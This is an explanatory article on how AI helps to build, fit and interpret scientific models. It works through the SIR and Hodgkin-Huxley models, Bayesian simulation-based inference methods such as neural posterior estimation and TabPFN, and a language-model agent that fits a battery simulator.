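# Building, fitting and interpreting scientific models with AI

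## Scientific models and the three steps of working with them

A scientific model is a simplified description of a system in equations or computer code. Epidemiologists use models to estimate how far an outbreak will spread, and neuroscientists use them to explain why a nerve cell fires. For most of the history of science, people wrote such models by hand, adjusted them to fit measurements and argued about what the result meant. Over the past decade, researchers have handed parts of this work to AI systems. Some of these are neural networks that estimate a model's unknown numbers. Others are language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which are trained on text and code and can write a whole scientific model as a program.

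On 6 November 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, an article by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, three machine-learning researchers in Tübingen, Germany. They lay out a program with three steps, which are constraining, building and interpreting models. Constraining, more commonly called fitting, means using data to narrow down the numbers in a model. Building means choosing the equations that the numbers go into, and interpreting means working out what a scientist can learn about the real system from a model that fits.

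All three authors are grantees of Anthropic, the company that published them, through its AI for Science program, which gives researchers credits for using its language models. Their main technical work on the subject is ModelSMC, a method in which a language model writes and revises candidate models while an algorithm weighs them against data. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic for credits and list funding from the German Research Foundation and from a fellowship program of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, where two of the five authors work. Nearly all their experiments ran on Claude, which is a reason to want replications by people with no such ties. The code is public, so replication is possible, and the method also worked with a language model from OpenAI.

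### Mechanistic models

Suppose the number of people ill with a new infection grows by about 20% a day. The quickest way to describe the data is to fit an exponential curve, I(t) = I₀e^(rt), by adjusting the growth rate r until the curve passes close to the points. This curve fit summarises the data but doesn't explain why the numbers rise.

The SIR model, which goes back to work by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927, describes the same outbreak through its causes. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and three equations give the daily change in each group:

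dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The first rate, β, is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. As the outbreak goes on, only a fraction S/N of the people they meet can still catch the disease, so there are βSI/N new infections per day. The second rate, γ, is the recovery rate, and an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, a person is infectious for an average of five days and at first infects two others in that time. The number of infected people initially grows at a rate of β − γ = 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. It stops growing once half the population has been infected, because from then on recoveries outnumber new infections.

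In the early weeks the exponential curve and the SIR model fit the data equally well, but only the SIR model can be used to predict what would happen if the city closed its schools. If that halved contacts between people, β would also halve, to 0.2, and the outbreak would stop growing. The exponential curve has no term for contacts, so it can't represent this change. A mechanistic model is one whose parts stand for causes in the system, as β and γ do here. Its main advantage is that scientists can use it to reason about interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system that the data do not yet include.

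A black-box predictor, such as a large neural network, is in this respect closer to the exponential curve. It may forecast next week's cases better than SIR, but its millions of internal numbers do not correspond to anything an epidemiologist could name or change. A neural network can likewise predict the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics. Wahl and colleagues left black-box predictors out of their comparisons for this reason. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, though, because β combines how often people meet with how easily the pathogen passes between them, and a virologist might call it a curve fit.

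Many mechanistic models today are simulators, or programs that produce artificial data. Wahl and colleagues define a model as code that turns two inputs into data. The first input is the context, the experimental conditions, which the scientist knows. For SIR, this is the size of each group at the start. The second is the set of parameters, adjustable numbers whose values the scientist does not know. The output can differ between runs with the same inputs because a realistic simulator includes chance, for instance in which infections a testing program detects.

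In SIR the parameters are β and γ. The structure is everything else: the three groups, the routes between them, and the assumption that infected people recover at a constant rate. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 changes a setting within the same model, but adding a group of people who have caught the disease and cannot yet pass it on gives a different model, with a fourth equation and a third rate. These changes call for different methods, because β can be adjusted in small steps to see whether the fit improves, while a group is either in the model or not. Schröder and Macke (2023), in *Simultaneous Identification of Models and Parameters of Scientific Simulators*, observe that many models consist of such discrete components and that scientists often choose among them by rule of thumb. The choice has become more pressing as computers have become faster. According to Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and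 colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, the bottleneck in many applications is now choosing among large families of plausible simulators rather than running them.

### The steps by hand: the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron

The best-known mechanistic model in neuroscience shows what each step asked of scientists before AI. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the action potential, the brief voltage pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. They treated the fibre's membrane as an electrical circuit:

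C dV/dt = I − g_Na(V − E_Na) − g_K(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that the experimenter injects. The remaining terms are the ion currents for sodium, potassium and a small leak. The conductance g measures how easily an ion crosses the membrane, and E is the voltage at which its net flow stops. The leak conductance is constant, but the sodium and potassium conductances change with voltage and time. The hard part of building the model was finding a rule for how they change.

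Hodgkin and Huxley took their clue from the shape of the currents. When they made the inside of the fibre more positive, the conductances rose after a delay, along an S-shaped curve. When they returned the voltage to rest, the conductances fell at once, exponentially and much faster than they had risen. As *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* recounts, the two men explained this with charged particles in the membrane. Several particles all had to move into a permissive position before ions could pass at a given spot, while a single particle moving back was enough to close it. For potassium they settled on four. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, all four are there with probability n⁴, and so

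g_K = g_K,max · n⁴, with dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n·n

where α_n and β_n are the rates at which particles move into and out of position (this β has nothing to do with the one in SIR). The fourth power reproduces both observations. While n climbs from near zero, n⁴ stays close to zero for a time and then rises steeply, which gives the delay and the S-shape. When n decays as e^(−t/τ), n⁴ decays as e^(−4t/τ), an exponential four times as fast. Sodium needed two further kinds of particle, which makes four differential equations in all. The choice of four was partly a matter of taste: Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the complication.

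To fit the model, they used the voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter records the current. With V fixed, α_n and β_n are constants, and the equation for n has a simple exponential solution. The two men could therefore take one recording, find the pair of rates that matched it, and repeat this at other voltages. Then they looked for a formula through the resulting points. For potassium, with V in millivolts and a resting voltage of −65, the formulas are

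α_n = 0.01(V + 55) / (1 − e^(−(V+55)/10))

β_n = 0.125 e^(−(V+65)/80)

The full model has six such rates, and Hodgkin and Huxley fitted them without a computer. The formulas for these rates are smooth curves fitted to measured points, even though the model that contains them is mechanistic. The original recordings are no longer available, so the re-analysis in *Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model* had to start from data points measured by hand from the printed figures.

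The finished equations reproduced the action potential and its travel along the fibre but left their physical meaning open. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* credits Hodgkin and Huxley with postulating ion channels, the proteins that let particular ions through the membrane. According to the history in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, however, their 1952 papers never refer to channels and do not commit to any structure behind the changing conductances. The second account is more credible because it rests on what the papers contain. In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed that the channels exist, using a technique for recording from a tiny patch of membrane. Neuroscientists now read g_K as a measure of how many potassium channels are open, an interpretation that came from new experiments and not from a better fit.

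The work also returned to the building step after an experiment contradicted the existing theory. In Julius Bernstein's theory, which prevailed before the war, the membrane briefly lets all ions through during an action potential, so the voltage across it should fall to about zero. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley put an electrode inside the axon and found that the voltage went well past zero. Adjusting the numbers in Bernstein's theory could not explain this overshoot, so the structure had to change. An inrush of sodium would explain it, but according to *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann’s patch electrode*, Hodgkin at first found this hard to believe because a hydrated sodium ion is larger than a hydrated potassium ion. In 1947 Hodgkin and Bernard Katz varied the sodium concentration and saw the height of the action potential change as the hypothesis predicted. The voltage-clamp experiments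 and the equations came after that.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is still being revised. It can show systematic errors when fitted to recordings from other neurons. Wahl and colleagues start with an eight-parameter version and use a language model to search for missing channels.

### Bayes' rule

Hodgkin and Huxley reported a single best value for each number. Much recent work asks instead how probable every possible value is, given the data. The tool for this is Bayes' rule. Write θ for the parameters and x for the observed data. Then

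p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ) p(θ)

The last factor, p(θ), is the prior, the probabilities that the scientist gives to the parameter values before seeing the data. The scientist can base it on earlier studies or give all physically plausible values equal probability. The factor p(x|θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the parameters had the values θ. The left side is the posterior, the probabilities of the parameter values once the data are taken into account. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every θ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

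To apply the rule to SIR, suppose ten people catch the disease on the same day and six of them have recovered five days later. Suppose also that γ can only be 0.2 or 0.1 per day, which correspond to average infections of five and ten days. A person recovers within five days with probability 1 − e^(−5γ), which is 63% for the first value and 39% for the second. The likelihood, which is the probability that exactly six of the ten recover in that time, is therefore 0.245 for γ = 0.2 and 0.105 for γ = 0.1. If both values were equally probable beforehand, the posterior is 70% for the shorter infection and 30% for the longer. An epidemiologist who had given the longer infection 80% beforehand, perhaps because related viruses behave that way, would still give it 63% afterward, because ten patients are too few to outweigh such a strong prior.

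Here the likelihood comes from a formula. For most simulators nobody can write one down, because too many random events inside the program could have led to the same output. It is still easy to draw a parameter value from the prior, run the simulator and record the output. As Anau Montel explains in an introduction to the subject, each pair of parameter value and output is a sample from the joint distribution p(x,θ) = p(x|θ)p(θ), and simulation-based inference needs only these samples to estimate a posterior.

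Bayes' rule also applies to whole models. If m stands for a structure, then p(m|x) ∝ p(x|m) p(m), with the difference that a structure alone does not determine how probable the data are. That depends on its parameters too, so one has to average over them:

p(x|m) = ∫ p(x|m,θ) p(θ) dθ

This average is the marginal likelihood. For the ten patients and the even prior, it is (0.245 + 0.105)/2 = 0.175. In a rival structure, every infection lasts exactly the same number of days, so after five days either everybody has recovered or nobody has. Six recoveries out of ten are then impossible whatever the duration, so the marginal likelihood is zero, which rules out the structure.

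A scientist has to build a model before fitting it. But when a computer compares structures in this way, building also depends on fitting, because the computer can't score a candidate without calculating how well it explains the data across its parameter values. ModelSMC repeats that calculation for every new program the language model writes. Fitting is therefore the step to understand first, and Macke and colleagues also put it before building.

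## Fitting parameters when many settings explain the data

A simulator computes data from parameters. For example, an epidemiologist who sets β and γ in the SIR model gets an epidemic curve. Fitting means working back from an observed curve to the β and γ behind it, which is called an inverse problem. This is hard because very different settings can produce the same data.

Statisticians call parameters non-identifiable when different values explain the data equally well. The transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ are an example in the first weeks of an outbreak. While almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, so we can estimate only the difference between the two rates from case counts. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.4 with γ = 0.2 just as well as β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1. If closing the schools halved β, the outbreak would stop growing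 under the first setting, but under the second it would still grow at 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 per day and double every two weeks. An epidemiologist who reported only the first setting as the best fit would be assuring the city, without support from the data, that closing the schools would stop the growth.

### A bill for two

Macke and colleagues discuss fitting under the heading "Splitting the bill". A restaurant bill is a simple enough example to solve exactly. Two people have eaten together, and a friend wants to know what each spent. From earlier meals, the friend expects each share to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 30 euros and a standard deviation of 10, so there is about a two-thirds chance that a given share is between 20 and 40 euros. The friend has no reason to think that one share depends on the other. The receipt is smudged, and the total looks like 70 euros,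 with an error of 2.

Before looking at the receipt, the friend expects a total of 60. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 10² + 10² = 200. The reading has a variance of 2² = 4. For Gaussian distributions, Bayes' rule amounts to a weighted average in which each piece of information counts in proportion to one over its variance:

total = (60/200 + 70/4) / (1/200 + 1/4) ≈ 69.8

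The total's standard deviation is now 1/√(1/200 + 1/4) ≈ 2.0, about as small as the smudge allows. The difference between the two shares still has its original variance of 200, because the receipt contains no information about it. Each share is half the total plus or minus half the difference, so its mean is 34.9 and its variance is (3.9 + 200)/4 ≈ 51, a standard deviation of 7.1. The correlation between the shares is (3.9 − 200)/(3.9 + 200) ≈ −0.96, so for each extra euro one diner spent, the friend should expect the other to have spent about a euro less.

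The best single answer is 34.9 each, but a split of 30 and 40 is more than three-quarters as probable. Even a receipt that gave the friend the exact total would hardly help, because the standard deviation of each share would only fall from 7.14 to 7.07. Seeing one diner's order would nearly settle both shares. If that share was 25, the estimate for the other would be 44.4, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The friend could work all of this out, including which measurement to take next, from the full posterior but not from the best fit alone.

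Some posteriors have separate peaks instead of one long ridge. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to the methods described below, gives the example of a simulated ball throw. The force is fixed, the tailwind varies at random, and the only measurement is the distance. A throw of 13 metres is consistent with a low angle or a high one, but not with anything in between. The average of the plausible angles therefore could not have produced the throw.

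### Why most simulators have no usable likelihood

The bill has a simple formula for its likelihood. For a simulator, the likelihood is a sum over every sequence of chance events inside the program that could have ended in the observed data. If z stands for one such sequence, then

p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x, z|θ) dz

In the ball throw, z is a single number, the strength of the wind, so the integral is manageable. But a program that makes a thousand yes-or-no random choices has 2^1000 possible histories, a number with 302 digits.

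Fitting to summary features makes the problem worse. A neuroscientist may want a simulated neuron to match a real one's average firing rate rather than its exact voltage at every millisecond. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, point out that infinitely many voltage traces share the same firing rate, so a likelihood for the rate would have to cover them all. They write that neuroscientists usually tuned parameters by hand instead, or ran a large search and discarded the simulations that did not match.

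Simulation-based inference needs only simulator runs, so the simulator can be written in any language and users don't need access to its equations. The methods differ in how they use the runs.

### Rejection sampling

The oldest method, approximate Bayesian computation, is similar to the search that neuroscientists were already doing. The scientist draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator once for each draw, and keeps the draws whose output is within some tolerance of the real data. The kept draws are an approximate sample from the posterior.

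For the bill, each draw is a pair of shares, and the simulator adds them up and applies a random reading error. A larger tolerance keeps more simulations but makes the estimate of the total less precise. With a tolerance of 1 euro, about 4.4% of the simulated readings are close enough to 70 to keep, and the corresponding totals have a standard deviation of 2.1, almost the correct value. A tolerance of 10 euros keeps 42% of the simulations, but the standard deviation rises to 5.7, nearly three times the correct value.

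Matching one number is easy, but if the data consisted of ten numbers, each with the same independent 4.4% chance of a match, only about one simulation in 40 trillion would match all ten. The scientist also has to define what "close" means, which is hard when the data mix firing rates, voltages and durations, and must repeat the filtering for each new data set.

### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) uses every simulation. It begins in the same way, with draws from the prior and one simulator run for each. Then a neural network trains on the resulting pairs of parameters and data. The network takes the data x as input, and its output is a probability distribution over the parameters, q(θ|x). Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average, over all simulated pairs, of

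−log q(θ|x)

This penalty is large when the network gives a low probability to the parameters that produced x. The network cannot give every θ a high probability, because probabilities must add up to one. For any particular x, the average penalty is smallest when q gives each θ a probability equal to its frequency among the simulations that produced x. These frequencies are the posterior. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, training therefore leads to the same posterior as Bayes' rule, without anyone calculating a likelihood.

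Suppose a network with a Gaussian output trains on simulated bills, each with a receipt reading x. It should learn a mean of 30 + 0.49(x − 60) and a standard deviation of 7.1 for each share, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two shares. At x = 70 the mean is 34.9, as before. If the same two people come back and the receipt reads 50, the network gives a mean of 25.1 at once, without new simulations. Researchers call this amortization, because the computation used for simulation and training is spread over all the data sets that follow.

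A Gaussian can't represent the two peaks in the ball throw's posterior, so many researchers use a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a Gaussian into the required form through a series of reversible steps. Deistler and colleagues trained one on 1,000 simulated throws, then used the same network to produce posteriors for throws of 13, 15 and 16 metres.

For large data sets, a second network can learn to compress the data while the first learns the posterior. In another of their examples, the data are signals from merging black holes, as two detectors would record them, with 8,192 time points each. The second network reduces these to 32 numbers. After training on 75,000 simulations, the two networks inferred the masses of both black holes within milliseconds. The simulator was simplified, with only two parameters, and the signals were synthetic, so the example shows the method's speed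 better than its reliability on real recordings.

If only one data set matters, learning the posterior for all possible ones is wasteful. Sequential versions of NPE work in rounds. After the first round, the scientist draws new parameter values from the provisional posterior instead of the prior, so that later simulations resemble the real data. The scientist must then correct the penalty, because the draws no longer follow the prior. The resulting network is also specialised to that one data set, so it loses the advantage of amortization.

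### Neural likelihood estimation

In neural likelihood estimation (NLE), the network instead takes the parameters as input and outputs a distribution over the data, q(x|θ), which approximates the missing likelihood. The scientist multiplies this by the prior and explores the product, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter values that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs no further simulations, but it can take seconds or minutes for each data set. A badly tuned walk gives a wrong posterior even when the network is accurate.

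NLE is most useful when an experiment consists of many repeated trials. If the trials are independent, their likelihoods multiply:

p(x₁, …, x_N | θ) ≈ q(x₁|θ) · … · q(x_N|θ)

The network therefore only has to learn what a single trial looks like. Deistler and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of decision-making in which noisy evidence builds up to a threshold that triggers a choice. They trained a network on 200,000 single trials and used it for one simulated subject with 100 trials and another with 200. NPE would have needed up to 200 simulated trials for every parameter setting. However, NLE took minutes to draw 1,000 samples from the second subject's posterior, and it tends to become less accurate as trials accumulate.

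A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a classifier instead of learning a distribution. The classifier learns to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and data from pairs whose data came from a different parameter setting. The odds it assigns to a pair being genuine are an estimate of p(x|θ)/p(x), and multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. Classifiers are often easier to train, but sampling from the posterior still requires the random walk.

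In ModelSMC, Wahl and colleagues use NLE to estimate each candidate program's marginal likelihood during the search. They average over the parameters because a score based on one best setting would depend on how well that setting was chosen. Once the search has found a program worth using, they use NPE to infer its parameters.

### Fitting neurons and a crab's stomach rhythm

NPE had worked on small test problems before Gonçalves and colleagues applied it to full-sized models in neuroscience in 2020. They began with a simple model of how a visual neuron responds to light. This model has a likelihood, so a conventional method could supply a reference posterior to check NPE against. NPE came close to the reference with 10,000 simulations and was more accurate than approximate Bayesian computation. In a harder version, where the data consisted of 1,681 numbers, NPE again matched the reference,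 while an improved form of rejection sampling with the same number of simulations failed to find the pattern of light to which the neuron responded. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that NPE is accurate, because the later examples have no reference for the whole posterior.

Gonçalves and colleagues next tested amortization on a public database of 350 published models of one class of potassium channel. They wanted to describe all of them with a single flexible model that has eight parameters. They ran this model a million times, which took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and spent another 150 hours training the network. The trained network then computed each posterior in less than 10 milliseconds, and all 350 in a few seconds. For more than 90% of the channels, the fitted model's response had a correlation above 0.98 with the original. One of the poorer fits missed the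 shape of the current's onset. Fitting that channel's curves directly gave no better result, so the error came from the eight-parameter model and not from the fitting.

They also fitted a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron model with eight unknown parameters. When they gave the network only the number of voltage pulses, the posterior was broad, and neurons simulated from it fired the right number of times but at the wrong moments. When they gave it seven features of the voltage, the posterior narrowed around the true values. On eight recordings from real neurons, the data constrained the densities of the sodium and potassium channels fairly well and the leak conductance poorly. Hodgkin and Huxley had avoided some of this ambiguity by using the voltage clamp.

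For comparison, the team ran a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. Its best settings matched the data as well as those from NPE but covered only small parts of the posterior. A neuroscientist who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how well the parameters were known.

The most ambitious example was a circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis* that produces a rhythm for its stomach muscles. The simulator has 31 parameters, with eight conductances for each of three model neurons and one parameter for each of the seven synapses connecting them. Trying just two values for each parameter would take more than two billion simulations. Gonçalves and colleagues fitted the simulator to one recording from a crab, summarised as 18 features such as the length of a cycle and the delays between neurons.

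Two settings from the posterior had widely different conductances but produced almost the same rhythm as the recording. A continuous path of settings connected them, and the rhythm persisted along it. The rhythm quickly broke down when the settings moved off the path in the most sensitive direction. The two diners' shares can likewise vary a lot as long as they vary together.

Most of the 31 parameters looked almost unconstrained when the researchers examined them one at a time. But when they drew each parameter independently from its own plausible range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. In the bill example, drawing the two shares independently from their posteriors would give totals with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2. When the researchers held 29 parameters fixed, the remaining two were narrowly confined and often strongly correlated. Separate error bars for each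 parameter would not have shown either the narrow confinement or the correlations.

Some of the correlations suggest how a crab keeps its rhythm stable. In all three model neurons, a stronger fast potassium current went together with a stronger second current, which turns on when the voltage falls. Experimenters had already observed this compensation in two of the real neurons. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the direction of the relationship, not its size.

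Gonçalves and colleagues considered problems with more than about 30 parameters difficult for their method. They also warned that no test could rule out a separate region of good settings that the simulations had missed.

### Preparing the simulations

The guide by Deistler and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2020 paper, shows how the procedure has settled since then. The scientist first simulates from the prior and checks whether the real data fall within the range of the results. If the prior is too narrow, it may exclude the true values. If it is too wide, most simulations produce behaviour never seen in experiments. Scientists often give all values within some bounds equal probability, but this is less neutral than it looks because it depends on the scale used for the parameter. For example, making all recovery rates equally likely makes some durations of an infection more likely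 than others.

The number of simulations a problem needs is hard to predict. Most successful applications have used at least a few thousand. Deistler and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations across 106 published applications.

They also repeated the crab example with three million simulations. Many of these had undefined features, since a circuit that never fires in bursts has no burst duration, so they filled the gaps with implausibly large values to let the network use every run. They trained five networks from different random starting points. Each gave a posterior that was slightly too narrow, but the average of the five was well calibrated. Random starting points can matter in smaller problems too. *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles* retrained its networks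 on the same task from different starting points. The posteriors kept their general shape and varied most where they were broad, which is where the data constrained the parameters least.

### Checking a fitted posterior

Nobody knows the correct posterior for a realistic simulator, so scientists test the estimate indirectly. In a posterior predictive check, they draw parameters from the fitted posterior, run the simulator with them and compare the output with the real data. If the two clearly differ, either the network needed more simulations or the simulator can't reproduce the data.

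A good match is weak evidence that the network's uncertainty estimates are right. If a faulty network assigned 100% probability to one diner having spent 60 euros and the other 10, the simulated receipts would still total about 70, and the check would pass. It would also pass if the network found only one of the two possible angles for the ball.

Simulation-based calibration tests the network's uncertainty estimates. The scientist draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and gives the network only the data. The scientist then draws, say, 99 values from the network's posterior and notes the rank of the true value among them. The true value and the data came from the same simulation, so if the posterior is correct, the true value is one more draw from it, and all 100 ranks are equally likely. After several hundred repetitions, the ranks should form a flat histogram. If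 the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside them too often and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks gather in the middle.

This test can miss errors too. A network that ignores the receipt and always returns the prior, 30 with a standard deviation of 10, passes perfectly because the true shares do follow the prior. The test also looks at only one parameter at a time, so if a network gets the mean and standard deviation of each share right but misses the correlation between the shares, the ranks are still flat. A posterior predictive check would find this second error, because the simulated receipts would have a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 2.8.

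Another test, expected coverage, checks all the parameters together. For instance, the region to which the network gives 50% probability should contain the true parameters half the time. For the network that misses the correlation, it would contain them about 60% of the time. A network that returns the prior also passes this test, so Deistler and colleagues recommend comparing simulations from the posterior with simulations from the prior to see whether the data have changed anything.

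Both calibration tests need a new posterior for every simulated data set. With NPE that takes milliseconds each time, but with NLE it means another random walk, so NLE can need more computation to check even though it needs less to train. Both tests also average over many data sets, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Local tests examine the posterior for one observation. Deistler and colleagues ran one for the crab recording, which required 20,000 extra simulations and training another classifier, which can itself be wrong. Because calibration tests use only simulated data, a network can pass them and still return a meaningless posterior for a real recording that no setting of the simulator could produce.

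## Fitting with pretrained networks and language-model agents

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) still requires an expert to choose a network, train it on thousands of simulations and retrain it if the checks fail. Researchers have automated more of this work by using a network that somebody else has already trained on other data, or by showing the simulator's output to a language model, which proposes new parameter values each round, much as a human modeller would.

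### A network trained on artificial tables

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network that predicts missing values in tables. Its developers trained it entirely on artificial tables. To make one, a program invents random rules of cause and effect between the columns and then generates rows that follow them. During training, the network receives a table T and the known part x of one further row, and it outputs a probability distribution for the hidden value y in that row. The penalty is

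−log q(y|x, T)

This is the same penalty as in NPE, except that the table is now part of the input. An NPE network's weights store what it has learned about one simulator. TabPFN has learned how to make inferences from a table it has never seen, so its weights can stay fixed when the problem changes. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a fitting method, now usually called NPE-PFN. Macke and Gedon, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the Anthropic article. The scientist draws parameters from the prior and runs the simulator as before, then records each run as one row of a table. The simulated data go into the known columns, and a parameter goes into the column to predict. The real measurement is added as one more row, with the parameter left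 blank. TabPFN then predicts a distribution for the blank, which estimates the posterior.

TabPFN predicts only one number at a time, so a model with several parameters needs several steps. For two parameters, the rules of probability give

p(θ₁, θ₂|x) = p(θ₁|x) · p(θ₂|θ₁, x)

In the restaurant example, TabPFN would first estimate one diner's share from the receipt of 70 euros, ideally with a mean of 34.9 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The program draws a value from this distribution, say 25, and moves that diner's share into the known columns. TabPFN then estimates the other share from the receipt and the 25 euros, which should give a mean of 44.4 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Repeating this many times produces pairs of shares with the correct strong correlation. A draw for a model with 31 parameters takes 31 such steps. Vetter and colleagues tried up to ten different orders of the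 parameters on each test problem and found almost no difference in accuracy.

The same network can estimate a likelihood if the parameters go into the known columns and the data become the values to predict. Wahl and colleagues use this variant, NLE-PFN, in ModelSMC so that they don't have to train a new network for every candidate program.

### Choosing which simulations to show the network

Vetter and colleagues used TabPFN v2, which works well with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns. If there are more simulations, they keep the 10,000 whose output is closest to the real data. Rejection sampling also keeps simulations close to the data, but it treats their parameters as the posterior, which gave too wide an answer when the tolerance was large. TabPFN instead uses the simulations to estimate how the parameters depend on the data.

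Suppose we keep all simulated receipts between 60 and 80 euros. The totals behind them have a standard deviation of 5.7. The table also shows that higher readings go with higher totals, so TabPFN can estimate the total for a reading of exactly 70, where the correct standard deviation is 2. In general, if a filter f(x) depends only on the data and does not exclude the real observation x₀, it cancels out:

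f(x₀) p(x₀, θ) / ∫ f(x₀) p(x₀, θ′) dθ′ = p(θ|x₀)

The filter therefore doesn't bias the posterior in principle. A new observation needs only a new selection from the same simulations, so the method keeps the main benefit of amortization. With 100,000 simulations, filtering made the estimates significantly more accurate, while putting all the simulations into the table gave no improvement over a smaller table.

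Newer versions accept larger tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives limits of a million rows with 200 columns, 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. These figures come from tests on ordinary prediction tasks, which only require an accurate prediction for each row. Fitting a simulator also requires correct uncertainty and correlations between parameters, so the larger limits may not apply.

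### How many simulations it saves

Vetter and colleagues first tested NPE-PFN on small problems with known posteriors. They scored each estimate by training a classifier to distinguish draws from the estimated posterior from draws from the correct one. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is always right. With 100 simulations, NPE-PFN was far more accurate than trained NPE and NLE networks on most problems. With 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, it was still competitive, but a trained network did better on some problems.

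They then returned to the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with eight unknown parameters and fitted it to ten recordings from real cells. A sequential version of NPE-PFN needed only about a tenth as many simulations as a trained network to match the recordings equally well. A few of the ten fits were visibly poor. In a test on simulated data, the non-sequential version was well calibrated with 1,000 and with 100,000 simulations but slightly overconfident with 10,000.

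The crab circuit is harder because about 99% of settings drawn from the prior produce no recognisable rhythm. The researchers began with 5,000 simulations, of which about 50 were usable. They also used TabPFN as a classifier to predict which settings would work, and ran 45 more rounds of 1,000 simulations each. At the end, 97% of settings drawn from the posterior gave usable output, and the simulated rhythm closely resembled the real one.

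This took 50,000 simulations in total to fit a single recording. Gonçalves and colleagues had used 18 million, but their network could fit any recording. The best earlier method that also fitted a single recording needed 150,000, three times as many as NPE-PFN. NPE-PFN first overtook that method after ten rounds and about an hour of computing, and stopping there would make the difference closer to tenfold. Both comparisons measure how well the simulations match the recording, so they don't show whether the posterior has the right width.

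A test by researchers outside Tübingen supports the claim that NPE-PFN is efficient but also shows where it fails. In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) compared it with a trained NPE network and with their own hybrid, in which TabPFN compresses the data and a trained network estimates the posterior. With 10,000 simulations each, NPE-PFN was the most accurate on 11 of 17 problems. But on several problems, even the best method was far from the correct posterior. On three time-series simulators, the best method's median score was 0.86. On a problem with a simple likelihood and a complicated posterior, the two methods that use TabPFN stayed inaccurate however many simulations they had, while a neural likelihood method kept improving.

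One reason for such failures is that TabPFN has its own prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's uncertainty reflects the artificial tables it was trained on. If a simulator's output is unlike those tables, TabPFN's inferences may be wrong, and the scientist has no training step in which to correct them. Unlike a sufficiently flexible NPE network, TabPFN is not guaranteed to approach the correct posterior as simulations are added, so the calibration checks matter at least as much as they do for a trained network.

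It is also slow to sample from. In the crab example, choosing the next 1,000 settings took about seven minutes on a fast graphics processor once the table was full. If the data have too many columns, a separate network has to compress them first. In most of Vetter and colleagues' tests of this kind, an NPE network that learned the compression and the posterior together did better.

### An agent that adjusts a battery simulator

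Battery engineers face a similar inverse problem. Simulators of lithium-ion cells need microscopic quantities, such as electrode thickness and porosity, that are often impossible to measure without destroying the cell. Engineers instead infer them from the voltage, current and capacity measured as the cell charges and discharges. In *Battery-Sim-Agent*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave this fitting problem to OpenAI's language model o3, connected to the open-source battery simulator PyBaMM.

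After each run, the agent receives a short report on how the simulation differs from the target. It might list an 8% error in capacity, a constant-current charging phase that is two minutes too short and a voltage plateau that is 0.02 volts too low. The report comes with a plot of the two curves overlaid and a note on whether the simulation finished. The agent also has a memory of its earlier changes and their results, along with rules of thumb from experts, such as that a thicker negative electrode raises the capacity. Twenty trial runs at the start add rules about how the parameters affect this cell.

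The agent then writes down a physical explanation. For instance, if the voltage drops too early, ions may be moving too slowly through the electrolyte. The agent turns the explanation into new values for some of the parameters. A program keeps these values within physical limits, and the simulator runs again. The search lasts up to 80 rounds.

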